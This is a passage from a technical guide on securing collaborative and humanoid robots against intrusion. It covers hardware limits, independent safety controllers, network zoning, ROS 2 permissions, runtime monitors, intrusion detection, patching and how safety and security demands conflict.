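Excluding attacks because the warehouse has a firewall would also be a mistake for some humanoids. To attack the Unitree G1, a hacker only had to be within Bluetooth range, and one hacked G1 could attack another. The threat model should therefore treat every other robot as untrusted, including identical ones owned by the same company. A delivery driver's phone or a visiting supplier's demonstration robot may first bring the attack into the building.

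## Defences that hold when the main controller is compromised

An intruder who takes over the motion controller can send the arm anywhere its motors can move it, unless something outside the controller stops it. The most dependable limits are those nobody can change from a computer, such as the arm's weight or a relay that cuts power to the motors. Software defences can respond to far more situations, but they fail if the intruder also reaches the computer they run on or the data they use.

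### Light arms, weak motors and steel stops

A light, weak arm limits the harm that any remote attacker can do, even a state, but it is also less useful. An arm that can exert only 50 newtons, the limit for Class I robots, cannot lift a 6-kilogram part.

Motor power limits how fast an arm can push hard, but not how hard it can push:

power = force × speed

A small motor makes blows less dangerous but can still crush a trapped hand, because gears can trade speed for force. Ignoring friction, a 100-watt motor can push with 100 newtons at 1 metre per second or, with different gears, with 1,000 newtons at 0.1 metres per second. A slip clutch, which gives way above a set torque, also limits the force of slow pushing. If it slips at 40 newton-metres, the joint can push with at most 50 newtons at 0.8 metres from its axis, but with up to 200 newtons at 0.2 metres.

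Gleirscher and Calinescu classify light parts and flexible surfaces as measures that reduce the harm from an accident, and fences and interlocks as measures that prevent the hazard. An integrator who relies on a light arm should therefore expect a compromised robot to hit people, and choose a tool that does little harm when it does. A rounded gripper is safer than one with exposed edges, and a spring that holds the gripper closed keeps it from dropping its load when the power fails. An automatic tool changer can undo this choice, because an intruder could make the arm fetch a blade from the rack.

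A steel stop bolted to a joint keeps the arm out of an area permanently. It has to absorb the energy of a moving arm:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An arm with an effective mass of 50 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second has 100 joules of kinetic energy. A steel stop that halts the arm over 2 centimetres must resist with an average force of 5,000 newtons, plus whatever force the motor is still applying. Steel stops cost little, but an employee with a spanner can remove one, and moving the workbench may leave a stop in the wrong place.

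### Stops that bypass the motion controller

A hardwired stop doesn't rely on messages that a remote intruder could forge, and a scanner can trigger the stop through its own pair of wires. The wiring adds cost and can signal "stop" but not "a person is 1.2 metres away and walking". It also doesn't protect against an insider who bridges two terminals in the cabinet. If the scanner has a network port for adjusting its protective field, a remote attacker may still be able to shrink the field.

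The category of stop also affects how far a robot travels after its controller is compromised. In a category 1 stop, the motion controller often does the braking before a relay cuts the power. Suppose the relay waits half a second and the arm is moving at 1 metre per second. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, a working controller stops the arm within 20 centimetres. If a compromised controller keeps the arm moving at the same speed, it travels 50 centimetres before the power goes off, and another 20 if the mechanical brakes slow it at the same rate. The separation distance has to allow for all 70 centimetres, unless the safety controller checks that the arm is slowing and cuts the power early if it isn't.

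### An independent safety controller

A safety controller can enforce more complicated rules than a relay, such as a speed limit that applies only near the hand-over area. It should stop an intruder who controls only the motion controller, provided it has its own sensors, stored limits and way to cut the power. The extra sensors and processors make the robot more expensive. Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues (2025), in *SESAME*, warn that replacing hardware safeguards with software makes robots more vulnerable to attack. A separate processor is therefore not enough if the same network messages can reprogram both controllers.

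The intruder can still make any movement the limits allow, which is a good reason to set the limits close to what the task needs. If the welding robot never needs to move faster than 0.5 metres per second but its limit is 1.5, only an intruder benefits from the extra speed. Lowering the limit to 0.5 does not slow production, and it reduces the energy of the worst possible blow to a ninth.

#### Confirming changes at the robot

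Somebody has to be able to change the limits when the task changes. A secure procedure could work as follows:

1. The integrator prepares the new safety configuration and signs it with a private key.
2. The safety controller checks the signature, and checks that the version number is higher than the current one.
3. It displays each old and new value on its own screen while the arm is stationary.
4. A person at the cell compares the values with the approved change and turns a key switch.
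5. The safety controller stores the configuration and records who approved it.

The version check prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old, genuine configuration with looser limits. The key switch stops anyone who has stolen the signing key but cannot enter the building. The screen must belong to the safety controller, because Quarta and colleagues falsified what a pendant displayed.

This procedure requires a company with 200 robots to visit each one to make a change that affects them all. It fails if people turn the switch key without reading the values or leave it in the programming position, as someone did before the Triton attack. An insider with both the signing key and the switch key can also defeat it.

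#### Signed software

Signatures can protect the programs too. In secure boot, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and each program then checks the next in the same way. This prevents an attacker from installing changed software that survives a restart, even if the attacker controls the server that distributes updates.

A signature shows who approved a program, but not that the program is free of flaws. An intruder may use a flaw to take over genuine software while it runs, and keep control until the next restart. If someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, every robot that accepts the key is at risk. Owners also can't install their own software, and may get no updates if the manufacturer closes.

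### Network zones

Under IEC 62443, companies should group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. The table shows one possible way to divide the welding cell.

| Zone | Equipment | What may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Accounting and planning computers | Ordinary business traffic |
| Maintenance | A computer that outside contractors must log in to | Approved contractors, for a limited time |
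| Cell control | Motion controller, pendant and welding machine | Orders from one production server, and approved maintenance |
| Safety | Safety controller, scanner and light barrier | New settings that someone confirms at the cell |

Network zones mainly stop an intruder who has taken over an office computer or another robot. In a plant with 50 robot controllers on one open network, each controller can send messages to the 49 others, so there are 2,450 possible routes. If each controller can communicate only with the production server, there are 100, one in each direction per controller. In Design Engineering, Olesen of Universal Robots argued that the security of the whole network matters more than that of any single cobot. Olesen said a cobot is a poor starting point for attacks on other machines if the network has separate zones and restricted data flow, and unnecessary services are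 switched off.

The company has to maintain the rules for each conduit, and suppliers may take longer to solve problems remotely. An attacker can still misuse permitted traffic, for example by taking over the production server and ordering the robot to run the wrong program. A contractor's modem or a robot's Bluetooth connection can bypass the rules.

### ROS 2 messages

Programs in the robot software ROS 2 exchange messages through named channels called topics. Its optional security features give programs a certificate and a private key, encrypt messages, and use a permission file to determine which topics each program may read or write. This stops an outsider who has joined the robot's network but has no valid certificate.

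Permissions do much less against an intruder who is already inside an authorised program. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi studied robots that run programs from several companies. This is common, since 45 of the 54 open-source projects they examined used outside packages. They found that permissions depend on a program's name, so another program can take that name and use stolen credentials. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot restricted to the public area could open doors to private rooms.

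ROS 2 does not tell the receiver which program sent a message on a shared topic. Xia and colleagues used this weakness to make a simulated self-driving car miscalculate its position. On a mobile robot, it could cause the robot to drive into an area where it should slow down.

Stolen credentials are awkward to withdraw, because the owner must either wait for them to expire or replace the security files on every device and restart the programs. Robots that still exchange messages with the older ROS 1 are also vulnerable, because ROS 1 has no such protection and an attacker can send commands through the connecting software. Xia and colleagues recommend tying credentials to one particular program, authenticating the sender of each message and inspecting outside packages before use. The ROS 2 developers have acknowledged the problems.

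Even perfect authentication would show only that a command came from the motion planner. An attacker who controls the planner could therefore send dangerous commands that pass authentication.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a robot's behaviour while the robot works. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, calculates how dangerous the situation is, compares the result with stored limits, and permits, changes or stops the movement. Two projects from 2026 show how precise such a monitor can be and how much it still depends on its inputs.

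#### Separation limits in a control barrier function

A control barrier function gives a robot's current state a safety margin and restricts how quickly the robot may use that margin up. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built one from the standard's separation rules and tested it on a UR10e arm. The margin is

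h = d_min − C

where C is the smallest permitted distance, 0.25 metres in the tests, and d_min is a prediction. To calculate it, the controller measures the positions and speeds of the person and the arm, as well as the person's acceleration. It assumes that the arm keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The shortest distance between person and arm during this imagined stop is d_min.

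The controller then looks for a movement as close as possible to the planned one that satisfies

rate of change of h + γ × h ≥ 0

The constant γ sets how late the robot may react. At the researchers' value of 9.65 per second, a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink at up to 0.97 metres per second, but a margin of 1 centimetre may shrink only a tenth as fast. If the margin is negative, the robot has to move so that it grows. The controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

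The researchers compared three controllers in simulations of 15,000 seconds each, using the same recorded human movements. A lap is one round of a pick-and-place task.

| Controller | Laps | Planned positions reached | Average share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional separation monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
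| Barrier function that slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

Conventional monitoring assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, so the robot stopped often. The third controller completed 19 times as many laps. On the real arm it strayed from the path by 11 millimetres on average, compared with 23 for the second. An 11-millimetre error may be acceptable for moving boxes but would ruin a weld.

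Parma and colleagues write that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but in their physical test the margin was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because a fast approach left the motors too little time to reverse. They suggest increasing C, which would reduce the gain in speed. The calculation also missed its deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every 500 seconds, and the controller then reused its previous command.

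An intruder who controls the computer that runs the barrier function could remove the function. To protect against this, the function would have to run on a separate computer that checks every command before it reaches the motors.

#### LeanSafeHRC

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs apply to the monitor program itself, so a programmer cannot introduce mistakes by translating a proved design into other code.

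The monitor works in four stages:

1. It uses the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal to rate the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency.
2. It looks up which responses the safety policy permits at that level.
3. It chooses the mildest permitted response, which is to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.
4. It outputs the risk level and the response.

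The proofs show that the monitor never chooses a forbidden response, lets the robot continue normally only if it has rated the risk as safe, and never intervenes more than the policy requires. In seven test cases, it gave the expected responses. For example, excessive speed with the person at a safe distance led to "slow down", and excessive force led to a protective stop.

Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot. When somebody does, its output will have to go to equipment that can enforce a lower speed or cut the power, because a compromised motion controller could ignore a command to slow down.

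#### What happens when the sensor data are false

Like the safety functions described earlier, both methods guarantee at most a correct response to the data they receive.

Suppose the UR10e is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second from 1.3 metres away, and the person is walking towards it at a steady 1.6 metres per second. During the predicted stop, the arm covers 0.35 metres and the person 0.88, so the predicted minimum distance, d_min, is 0.07 metres. The margin is −0.18 metres, so the arm must brake or back away. If an attacker falsifies only the person's acceleration reading, so that the person appears to be slowing at 2 metres per second squared, d_min rises to 0.37 metres and the margin to +0.12. The arm may then continue towards the person even though the measured position and speed are correct.

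An even simpler change defeats LeanSafeHRC. If a sensor falsely reports that nobody is present, and the speed and force readings are normal, the monitor rates the risk as safe. All the proofs still hold while the arm hits somebody. They also hold if an intruder sets the stopping distance to zero, because they do not cover whether the thresholds are sensible. The monitor judges each set of readings separately, so it would not detect that a distance reading had been frozen for a minute.

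False readings can also stop a robot. In *PhantomTac* (2026), researchers injected false force readings into a humanoid's touch sensors while it moved its arm towards a vase. The readings crossed the collision threshold 2.3 seconds into the movement, before the hand had reached the vase, and the robot stalled. An attacker who could hide a real force might instead keep a robot pressing on somebody.

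A second sensor of a different type makes such attacks harder. Parma and colleagues used a radar sensor alongside their camera to confirm the person's position. If the safety controller always uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to falsify both to bring the arm too close. However, the robot will also stop unnecessarily more often, since an error in either sensor can now halt it.

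### Intrusion detection

Intrusion detection looks for signs of an attack in network traffic or in the robot's physical behaviour. It limits harm only if an alarm leads to a response in time. Papoutsakis and colleagues connect detection to automatic responses, but a response may never happen if a compromised controller has to carry it out.

#### Network traffic

Flooding attacks are easier to detect than attacks disguised as normal traffic. *Temporal Windowed and Internal Feature (TWIF) Transformer for Attack Detection in Robotics* reports an accuracy of 93.4% for a flooding attack on a robot system, but only 73.2% for a replay attack, in which the attacker resends genuine messages. More than a quarter of the detector's decisions are therefore wrong in the replay case, which is far too many to let it stop a production line automatically.

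Another weakness of some detectors that examine process readings is that they convert continuous measurements into a few labels before looking for anomalies, as Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* explains. If "normal speed" covers everything from 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second, an attacker could double the robot's speed without changing the label.

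#### Motor current

A motor's current shows how hard the motor is working, and an unexpected value may mean the robot is not doing its assigned task. *Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues) compares the torque calculated from motor current and joint position with the torque a mathematical model of the arm predicts.

One attack detector runs in a protected part of the same chip that controls the motors. The chip's hardware prevents ordinary software from accessing this part, which receives the detector's sensor data first. A timer regularly interrupts the motor-control program to run the detector. An intruder who has replaced that program should therefore be unable to disable the detector or falsify its inputs. If the detector finds an attack, it stops the motors, and someone has to restart the controller. Each check took about 1.4 milliseconds on a test board. The method needs no extra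 hardware if the robot already has a suitable chip.

The researchers simulated 14 attacks on a two-jointed arm following four paths. The table gives the results for the most sensitive of three signal-processing methods.

| What the attacker changed | Runs detected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Motor-control settings | 13 of 16 | 0.09 to 9.38 s |
| Position readings, with noise or a fixed error | 16 of 16 | 0.01 to 0.04 s |
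| Position readings, with a slowly growing error | 5 of 8 | 0.07 to 2.35 s |
| Commands to the motors | 16 of 16 | 0.08 to 0.83 s |

The detector found 50 of 56 attacks (89%) and raised no false alarms in the four normal runs. However, the researchers had set the thresholds so that those runs would not trigger an alarm, and the runs lasted only 40 seconds in total. Measurements from a real arm working normally were also far below the thresholds, but the researchers did not attack one.

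In one undetected run reported by Longari and colleagues, the arm ended up 28 centimetres from its intended path, far enough to hit a person or a welding machine. This casts doubt on their argument that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage. Their detector also assumes that the sensors and the path-planning computer have not been compromised. If an intruder changes the task program, the motors work exactly as hard as the new path requires, so the detector raises no alarm.

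#### Cameras, motion sensors and microphones

A detector with its own sensor need not rely on the robot's readings. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that used a camera above a Yaskawa arm in a working test cell, with software trained to estimate the joint angles from the picture. The researchers replayed readings from a normal cycle while the arm moved its gripper between 2 millimetres and 5 centimetres too low. The detector compared the camera's estimate with the reported angles and raised alarms earlier and more often than three alternatives, even when the gripper was only 2 millimetres too low.

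That sensitivity is surprising because the camera's estimates were wrong by 2.1 degrees on average, or about 2.6 centimetres at a reach of 0.7 metres. The software compensates by learning which errors are normal at each point in the cycle, but it may also have responded to small timing differences between the replayed readings and the video. Replaying normal readings during an unchanged movement would show whether it did.

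Aftabi and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of video frames. A cycle has 634 frames and lasts about 21 seconds, so this rate produces about three false alarms per cycle, or 540 an hour. Requiring three suspicious frames in a row would reduce this to about one every 74 hours if errors were independent. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for three frames would delay detection by less than a tenth of a second.

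The camera must have a clear view, and the company has to recalibrate the system if anyone moves the camera. Because the method detects false readings rather than wrong movements, an intruder who changed the task program but left the readings accurate would probably go undetected. The company therefore also needs to compare the movement with the approved program.

Motion sensors are cheaper and do not need a clear view. Kayan, Heartfield and colleagues attached one to a UR3e arm and detected unusual movements with about 98% accuracy as the arm performed three tasks (*Real-time Anomaly Detection for Industrial Robotic Arms using Edge Computing*). The anomalies were mostly physical disturbances, such as hitting the arm or adding weight, rather than attacks. Each calculation took 0.25 seconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres, so the detector is better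 suited to finding sabotage than to preventing a collision. The *CASPER* dataset comes closer to an attack because it records the movements, motor currents and network traffic of one of two UR3e arms as that arm's joint speed is changed.

Sound is another independent signal. *WaveVerif* (2025) reports identifying individual robot movements from microphone recordings with over 80% accuracy under baseline conditions. A company could use this to decide which workpieces to inspect, but an error rate of up to 20% would be too high for triggering automatic stops.

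### Protecting nearby machines

A collision zone around the welding machine, like the slow zone described earlier, should be configured in the safety controller, where an altered task program cannot remove it. The zone has to allow for the largest tool and workpiece, because an arm that stops at the boundary may be holding a long metal bar that extends past it.

Movements that protect people can damage equipment. In the UR10e tests, the controller that was free to leave its path avoided the person but could have swung into a nearby machine. The third controller prevented this by limiting how far each joint could stray from the path. Parma and colleagues list a basic limit of 4.43 radians, or about 254 degrees, which is too wide to protect anything and may be a misprint. An integrator would have to set the limit based on the actual clearance around the arm.

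The neighbouring machine should also enforce its own limits. A welding machine can keep its electrodes open until its own sensor detects a workpiece in place, whatever the robot's controller reports. A machine tool can keep its door locked while the spindle turns, and a motor drive can reject speeds above a limit that nobody can change over the network. Such a limit might have hindered an attack like Stuxnet. These measures do not protect against someone who can reprogram the neighbouring machine.

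A breakaway coupling between arm and tool protects both in a collision by releasing the tool above a set force, and it can open the stop circuit at the same time. If it releases at 300 newtons, the arm cannot push an expensive measuring probe much harder than that. But it may also release during a fast, legitimate movement with a heavy part, and the falling tool can injure someone.

### Recovering after an attack

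A company that can replace a compromised controller quickly has less reason to keep using it. Suppose a robot cell earns €5,000 a working day and a new controller takes 30 working days to arrive. Waiting costs €150,000, so a €20,000 spare pays for itself the first time the company needs it. Several identical cells can share a spare.

The company also needs backups of everything the installation needs to work, including the task programs, safety configuration, calibration data, network rules and the welding machine's settings. At least one copy should be offline, so that an intruder on the network cannot encrypt or change it. Copies from several dates are also useful, because an intruder may have altered the payload setting months before anyone noticed, and the latest backup would then restore the false value.

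A backup is dependable only if somebody has tested it. Maintainers can restore it to the spare controller once or twice a year, run the task slowly with nobody in the cell, and record how long the work takes. The test may reveal a missing password or a file the spare cannot read. It also shows whether the spare still runs old software with a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed.

After an attack, maintainers should copy the compromised controller's records before erasing anything, since investigators may need them to find out how the intruder got in. The maintainers should close that route before reconnecting the cell. The integrator then has to compare the restored safety settings with the signed originals and measure the arm's speed and stopping distance with separate instruments before anyone works beside the arm again.

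## Where safety and security measures conflict

A password that keeps an intruder from controlling a robot can also delay a colleague who is trying to free a trapped operator. A stop command that works over the network can protect people but also give an attacker an easy way to halt production. In such cases the company has to choose between safety and security, preferably before an emergency.

### Stopping without a login

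An emergency stop has to work for anyone. ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function. If the stop required a login, a visitor without an account could not use it on seeing an operator's sleeve caught in the gripper. Even a trained colleague might need five seconds to type a password, and an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 1.25 metres in that time.

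Security engineers object that if anyone can trigger an emergency stop, an attacker can too. If an intruder forges a stop in a welding cell every ten minutes, and the operator needs five minutes to look inside, reset the stop and restart, the cell loses half its output. The Vision 60 robot had this weakness, since anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could send it an emergency stop. Repeated false stops can also become a safety problem, because annoyed staff may disconnect whatever is causing them.

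Both engineers can get what they want if the company treats local and remote stops differently. A wired button on the cell needs no login, because a person has to be at the cell to press it. The robot should accept a stop over the network only from a device it has already authenticated, such as a paired pendant, so the user still has to press only one button.

The right to stop a robot should also be separate from the right to restart or reconfigure it:

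| Action | Who may do it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot at the cell | Anyone | None |
| Free a trapped person | Anyone at the cell | None |
| Stop the robot over the network | Users of approved devices | Device authenticated in advance |
| Reset and restart | Trained operators at the cell | Badge or key, after looking inside |
| Change the safety configuration | Named integrators and maintainers | Digital signature and key switch |

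ISO requires the stop to last until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. An earlier edition of the standard, which iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises, allowed a reset only where the person had triggered the stop. That is still a good rule for security, because it prevents a remote intruder from cancelling a stop that someone has triggered to protect a colleague.

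Access control can also create what Gleirscher and colleagues call "deadly conflicts", in which an access policy blocks data that people need to maintain safety. For example, a maintainer whose account expired overnight might be unable to see which protective device has failed. The simplest solution is to show the safety status to everyone at the cell and restrict only the ability to change it.

### When stopping is dangerous

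NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* explains that an emergency stop must not create additional hazards and must trigger protective movements where necessary. The same should apply to a stop that follows a suspected intrusion.

The response to a suspected intrusion should depend on the evidence. If the only sign is an unusual login, the company can disconnect the robot cell from the plant network and stop the robot once its gripper is empty and nobody is near. If the arm is moving in a way nobody can explain, it should usually stop at once.

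**A person is clamped.** An arm that stops with its brakes on may hold someone against a table. Moving the arm away would free them, but a compromised motion controller might push harder instead. It is safer to cut power to the motors and have colleagues support the arm, then free the person with a manual brake release that needs no login. Without support, a 10-kilogram arm with evenly distributed weight, stretched out horizontally with a 5-kilogram tool at its tip, would press on a hand under the tip with about 98 newtons when the shoulder brake opened.

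If a robot is holding a load with a vacuum gripper, cutting all power makes it drop the load, but if the power stays on, an intruder may still be able to command the gripper to open. The stop should keep the gripper powered but block commands from the motion controller. Staff can then clear the area below and lower the load with a hoist.

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, accepted motor commands over Bluetooth without a login. They concluded that a nearby attacker could switch off the suction that holds the robot to the glass, although they do not report making one fall. For this robot, the safe response is to stop moving and keep the suction on.

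Cutting the power to a humanoid that is standing or walking may make it fall, but leaving the power on may leave an intruder in control. The best solution is a separate controller that takes over the legs, lowers the robot into a crouch and then cuts the power. If this takes two seconds and a robot 1.7 metres tall keeps walking at 0.5 metres per second throughout, people need to be at least 2.7 metres away in case it falls, or farther if it is carrying a box.

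If the robot has no trustworthy second controller, the company has to choose between cutting the power, which could make the robot fall, and letting it keep moving under the intruder's control. Cutting the power is right if nobody is within falling distance or if the robot is already hitting someone. If a person is standing beside a robot that is still behaving normally, it may be safer to warn them and give them a few seconds to step back before cutting the power.

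### Patching and revalidation

A security patch changes the software on a machine already tested for safety. Quarta and colleagues note that updates can introduce new errors and may require unacceptable downtime. The integrator may also be unable to inspect the change, because some suppliers provide patches only as compiled programs. Johnson and Kelly (2019) add in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that several major patches can arrive in less time than it takes to repeat a full safety analysis.

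Delaying a patch is also risky. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* on industrial systems puts the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit, meaning a working method of attack, at 24 days in 2025. If a plant installs patches only during a maintenance stop every 90 days, and flaws are disclosed at random times between stops, the plant will wait more than 24 days to patch about 73% of them.

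How much to retest should depend on what the patch changes. A patch to the safety controller's software needs full validation. If the patch affects only the main computer and the safety controller is fully independent of it, a shorter test may be enough. Maintainers can first install the patch on a spare controller, run the same checks as after an attack, and trigger each protective stop. To match the tests to the patch, they need the manufacturer to state which functions it affects and to release security fixes separately from new features.

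Reverting to an earlier software version creates another conflict. Safety engineers want to be able to remove a patch that makes the arm behave badly, while security engineers want to stop attackers from reinstalling software with a known flaw. One solution is to allow the earlier version only if someone turns a key at the robot's cell, and to keep the cell off the network until a corrected patch arrives.

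#### How long robot patches take

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a doctoral thesis by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, reports that ABB fixed some flaws as early as 14 days after disclosure but took about 1,500 days on average. Some flaws in robots from MiR and Universal Robots had been unfixed for over a year. These figures are old and come from a database that Alias set up, and a few very old flaws can raise an average considerably.

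*Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) describes a test of a UR3 that still had several previously reported flaws, although company representatives had said that patches had been applied. By contrast, Universal Robots had a fix ready when it published its advisory on the PolyScope 5 flaw in May 2026. That is encouraging, but one case does not show how long the company usually takes to fix a flaw, and the advisory does not give the date of Claroty's report.

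Owners may also never hear of a flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found 38 flaws in consumer robots but chose not to request entries for them in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws, because they believe it does little to get products fixed. Since checking CVE alone can miss known flaws, a plant should also follow its suppliers' advisories and ask those suppliers directly about unpatched flaws.

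#### A rule for flaws with no patch

Dragos, an industrial security company, found in 2025 that 25% of advisories offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk, according to Dragos' *Launched*. Its press release on Business Wire gives 26%. When there is no patch, or the plant cannot install one yet, the user and integrator can work through these steps:

1. If the cell does not need the vulnerable service, switch it off.
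2. If the cell needs the service, allow only named computers to reach it, and test the block from another computer.
3. If other computers can still reach it, or attackers may control one of the named computers, ask whether an intruder could change or bypass a safety function. If the answer is yes or unknown, keep people out of the robot's reach with a fence, or with a scanner that cuts the power through its own circuit. If neither is possible, shut the robot down.
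4. If the safety functions would hold, keep working with lower speed limits and extra protection for nearby machines.
5. Give each temporary measure an owner and a review date, and return to step 1 if someone publishes an exploit.

The first two steps match Universal Robots' advice for the PolyScope 5 flaw. If a plant can't switch off the vulnerable Dashboard Server because a production server uses it to start programs, and can't restrict access to it either, step 3 applies. Nobody has shown publicly whether this flaw can affect the robot's safety limits, so people should stay out of the robot's reach.

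Speed matters even before any attack is known. GCVE (2026), a European catalogue of flaws, records CISA's 8 May judgement that attackers could automate the use of this flaw and that its technical impact was total.

The strongest objection to step 3 is that treating unknown risks as dangerous could keep a plant with many unpatched robots working behind temporary fences for months. The first two steps should deal with most flaws, though. Dragos judged that only 3% needed immediate action, while 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or be handled with other protective measures. But those figures cover industrial equipment in general, and a flaw that can wait in an empty pumping station may be urgent in a robot that works beside people.

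### Logs and worker privacy

Investigators need records to tell an attack from an accident. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, security staff may need logs as evidence of a crime, and safety staff need them to reconstruct an injury, but logging can slow critical services or even make them lock up.

A controller that records three 4-byte values for each of six joints, 500 times a second, produces 36,000 bytes a second, or about 3.1 gigabytes a day. Storing this much is cheap, but the controller has only 2 milliseconds for each cycle, so it misses its deadline if it waits 5 milliseconds for a disk to accept the data.

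The controller should instead copy the values into memory and let a separate computer save them. If that computer falls behind, the system should discard log entries rather than delay the arm. An intruder might flood the log so that the record of an action is discarded, so safety stops and configuration changes need reserved space, and the system should record how many entries it discarded. Keeping detailed measurements only for the minute around each stop would take about 2 megabytes per stop.

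Worker authentication is harder to settle because it uses data about people. A single login at the start of a shift doesn't show who is using the robot an hour later. Gleirscher and colleagues were investigating continuous checks based on how hard a worker pushes the robot, how their hands and eyes move, and their heart signals. Such checks could stop an untrained person from taking over a dangerous task, and the access policy could also prevent overlong shifts.

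However, heart signals may reveal an illness, and a record of every hand movement can easily be used to monitor performance. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest informed consent, but a worker who fears losing the job may not feel free to refuse. A system that checks someone every 10 seconds and wrongly rejects 1% of the checks would also interrupt them about 29 times in an eight-hour shift.

For the welding cell, requiring a badge to reset or reconfigure the robot would probably be enough, but a rejected badge must never disable a stop. The badge reader should be wired, since welding can interfere with wireless signals. The log can store a code instead of the worker's name, and the company can require two people, one of them a worker representative, to approve linking the code to a name after an incident.

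Detailed logs can also be a target for thieves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a robot lawnmower sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored 456 megabytes of maps of its owner's property. They found no way for the owner to refuse the data collection.

### How teams settle conflicts

A security engineer who adds an automatic lock to the teach pendant may not know that maintainers use the pendant to free trapped people. The safety engineer knows this but may hear about the lock only after installation. To avoid this, the two engineers can analyse the cell together from beginning to end, or work separately and meet at agreed times.

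Johnson and Kelly designed their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) so that safety and security teams work separately but exchange information and settle conflicts at synchronisation points. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) describes the technical process in five steps. The teams first agree on shared terms. They then carry out their safety and security analyses separately, link related results, and use the links to pass on later changes.

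The welding cell's safety and security engineers could hold synchronisation points after first listing hazards and threats, before commissioning, before each patch and after each incident. Before commissioning, the security engineer would propose the pendant lock, and the safety engineer would ask whether it affected the enabling switch, the emergency stop or the brake release. They could agree that the lock should block only program and configuration changes.

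A fully joint analysis should let people notice conflicts as they arise, including ones nobody had planned to discuss. But it takes a lot of time from security teams, which are often small. Johnson and Kelly also argue that unified methods tend to discard important information, especially about uncertainty, and that none has been widely adopted. In SSAF, the two analyses can become inconsistent between meetings, and a missing link can hide a conflict.

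#### Does either approach work?

In their case study, Johnson and colleagues linked 27 design requirements from IEC 61508 with 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They built a model to estimate which kinds of safety requirement a security failure might affect. The case study shows that engineers can make such links, but it relied on expert judgement to make them. The researchers acknowledge that showing how well SSAF handles the trade-offs would require a full industrial evaluation.

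The evidence for joint methods is somewhat more direct but still thin. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a comparison by Wei and Madnick, who applied two joint methods, STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, to software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. Johnson and Kelly cite another car study that found significant limitations in STPA-Sec.

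*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) found that STPA, the safety method behind STPA-Sec, produced more software safety requirements than two traditional methods but took inexperienced analysts longer. The experiment did not test security. None of these studies shows that a joint method or SSAF prevents more injuries or attacks in a robot cell.

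Synchronisation points are probably the better choice for a small integrator because they need fewer hours from security specialists, who are scarce. The safety and security teams should still analyse stops, restarts and updates together, since conflicts are most likely there.

### Who is accountable

Several departments may each assume that another is responsible for a robot's security. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) describes how production staff see the robot as a piece of equipment, while IT staff look at its network traffic, maintainers at its availability and safety staff at its hazards. Responsibility is also unclear between users and outside companies. *Industrial robot ransomware* criticises cobot manufacturers for leaving security "up to the end user". But *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* reports that 86% of respondents at a European robotics conference in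 2020 thought integrators and manufacturers should be responsible for cyber incidents, and only 14% named the user. The number of respondents is unknown.

It is more useful to assign each decision to whoever has the information and control to make it. The following division would suit the welding cell. Legal duties to update products and report flaws apply whatever the companies agree.

| Subject | Manufacturer | Integrator | User |
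|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | States what happens to the arm and gripper when power fails | Chooses and tests the stop for the whole cell | Trains staff to free a trapped person |
| Patching | Supplies the patch and states which functions it affects | Specifies and carries out the safety tests | Decides when to install it and keeps people out if necessary |
| Monitoring | Prevents logging from delaying control | Chooses which events to record | Limits who can read the records and for how long |

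The user also needs to name one person who can order people out of the cell when a security flaw has no patch. This person should not be the production manager, who would have to weigh the risk of an injury against a delivery that would certainly be late. If the integrator's contract ended at handover, the user has to pay someone to repeat the safety tests after each patch, and should budget for this when buying the robot.
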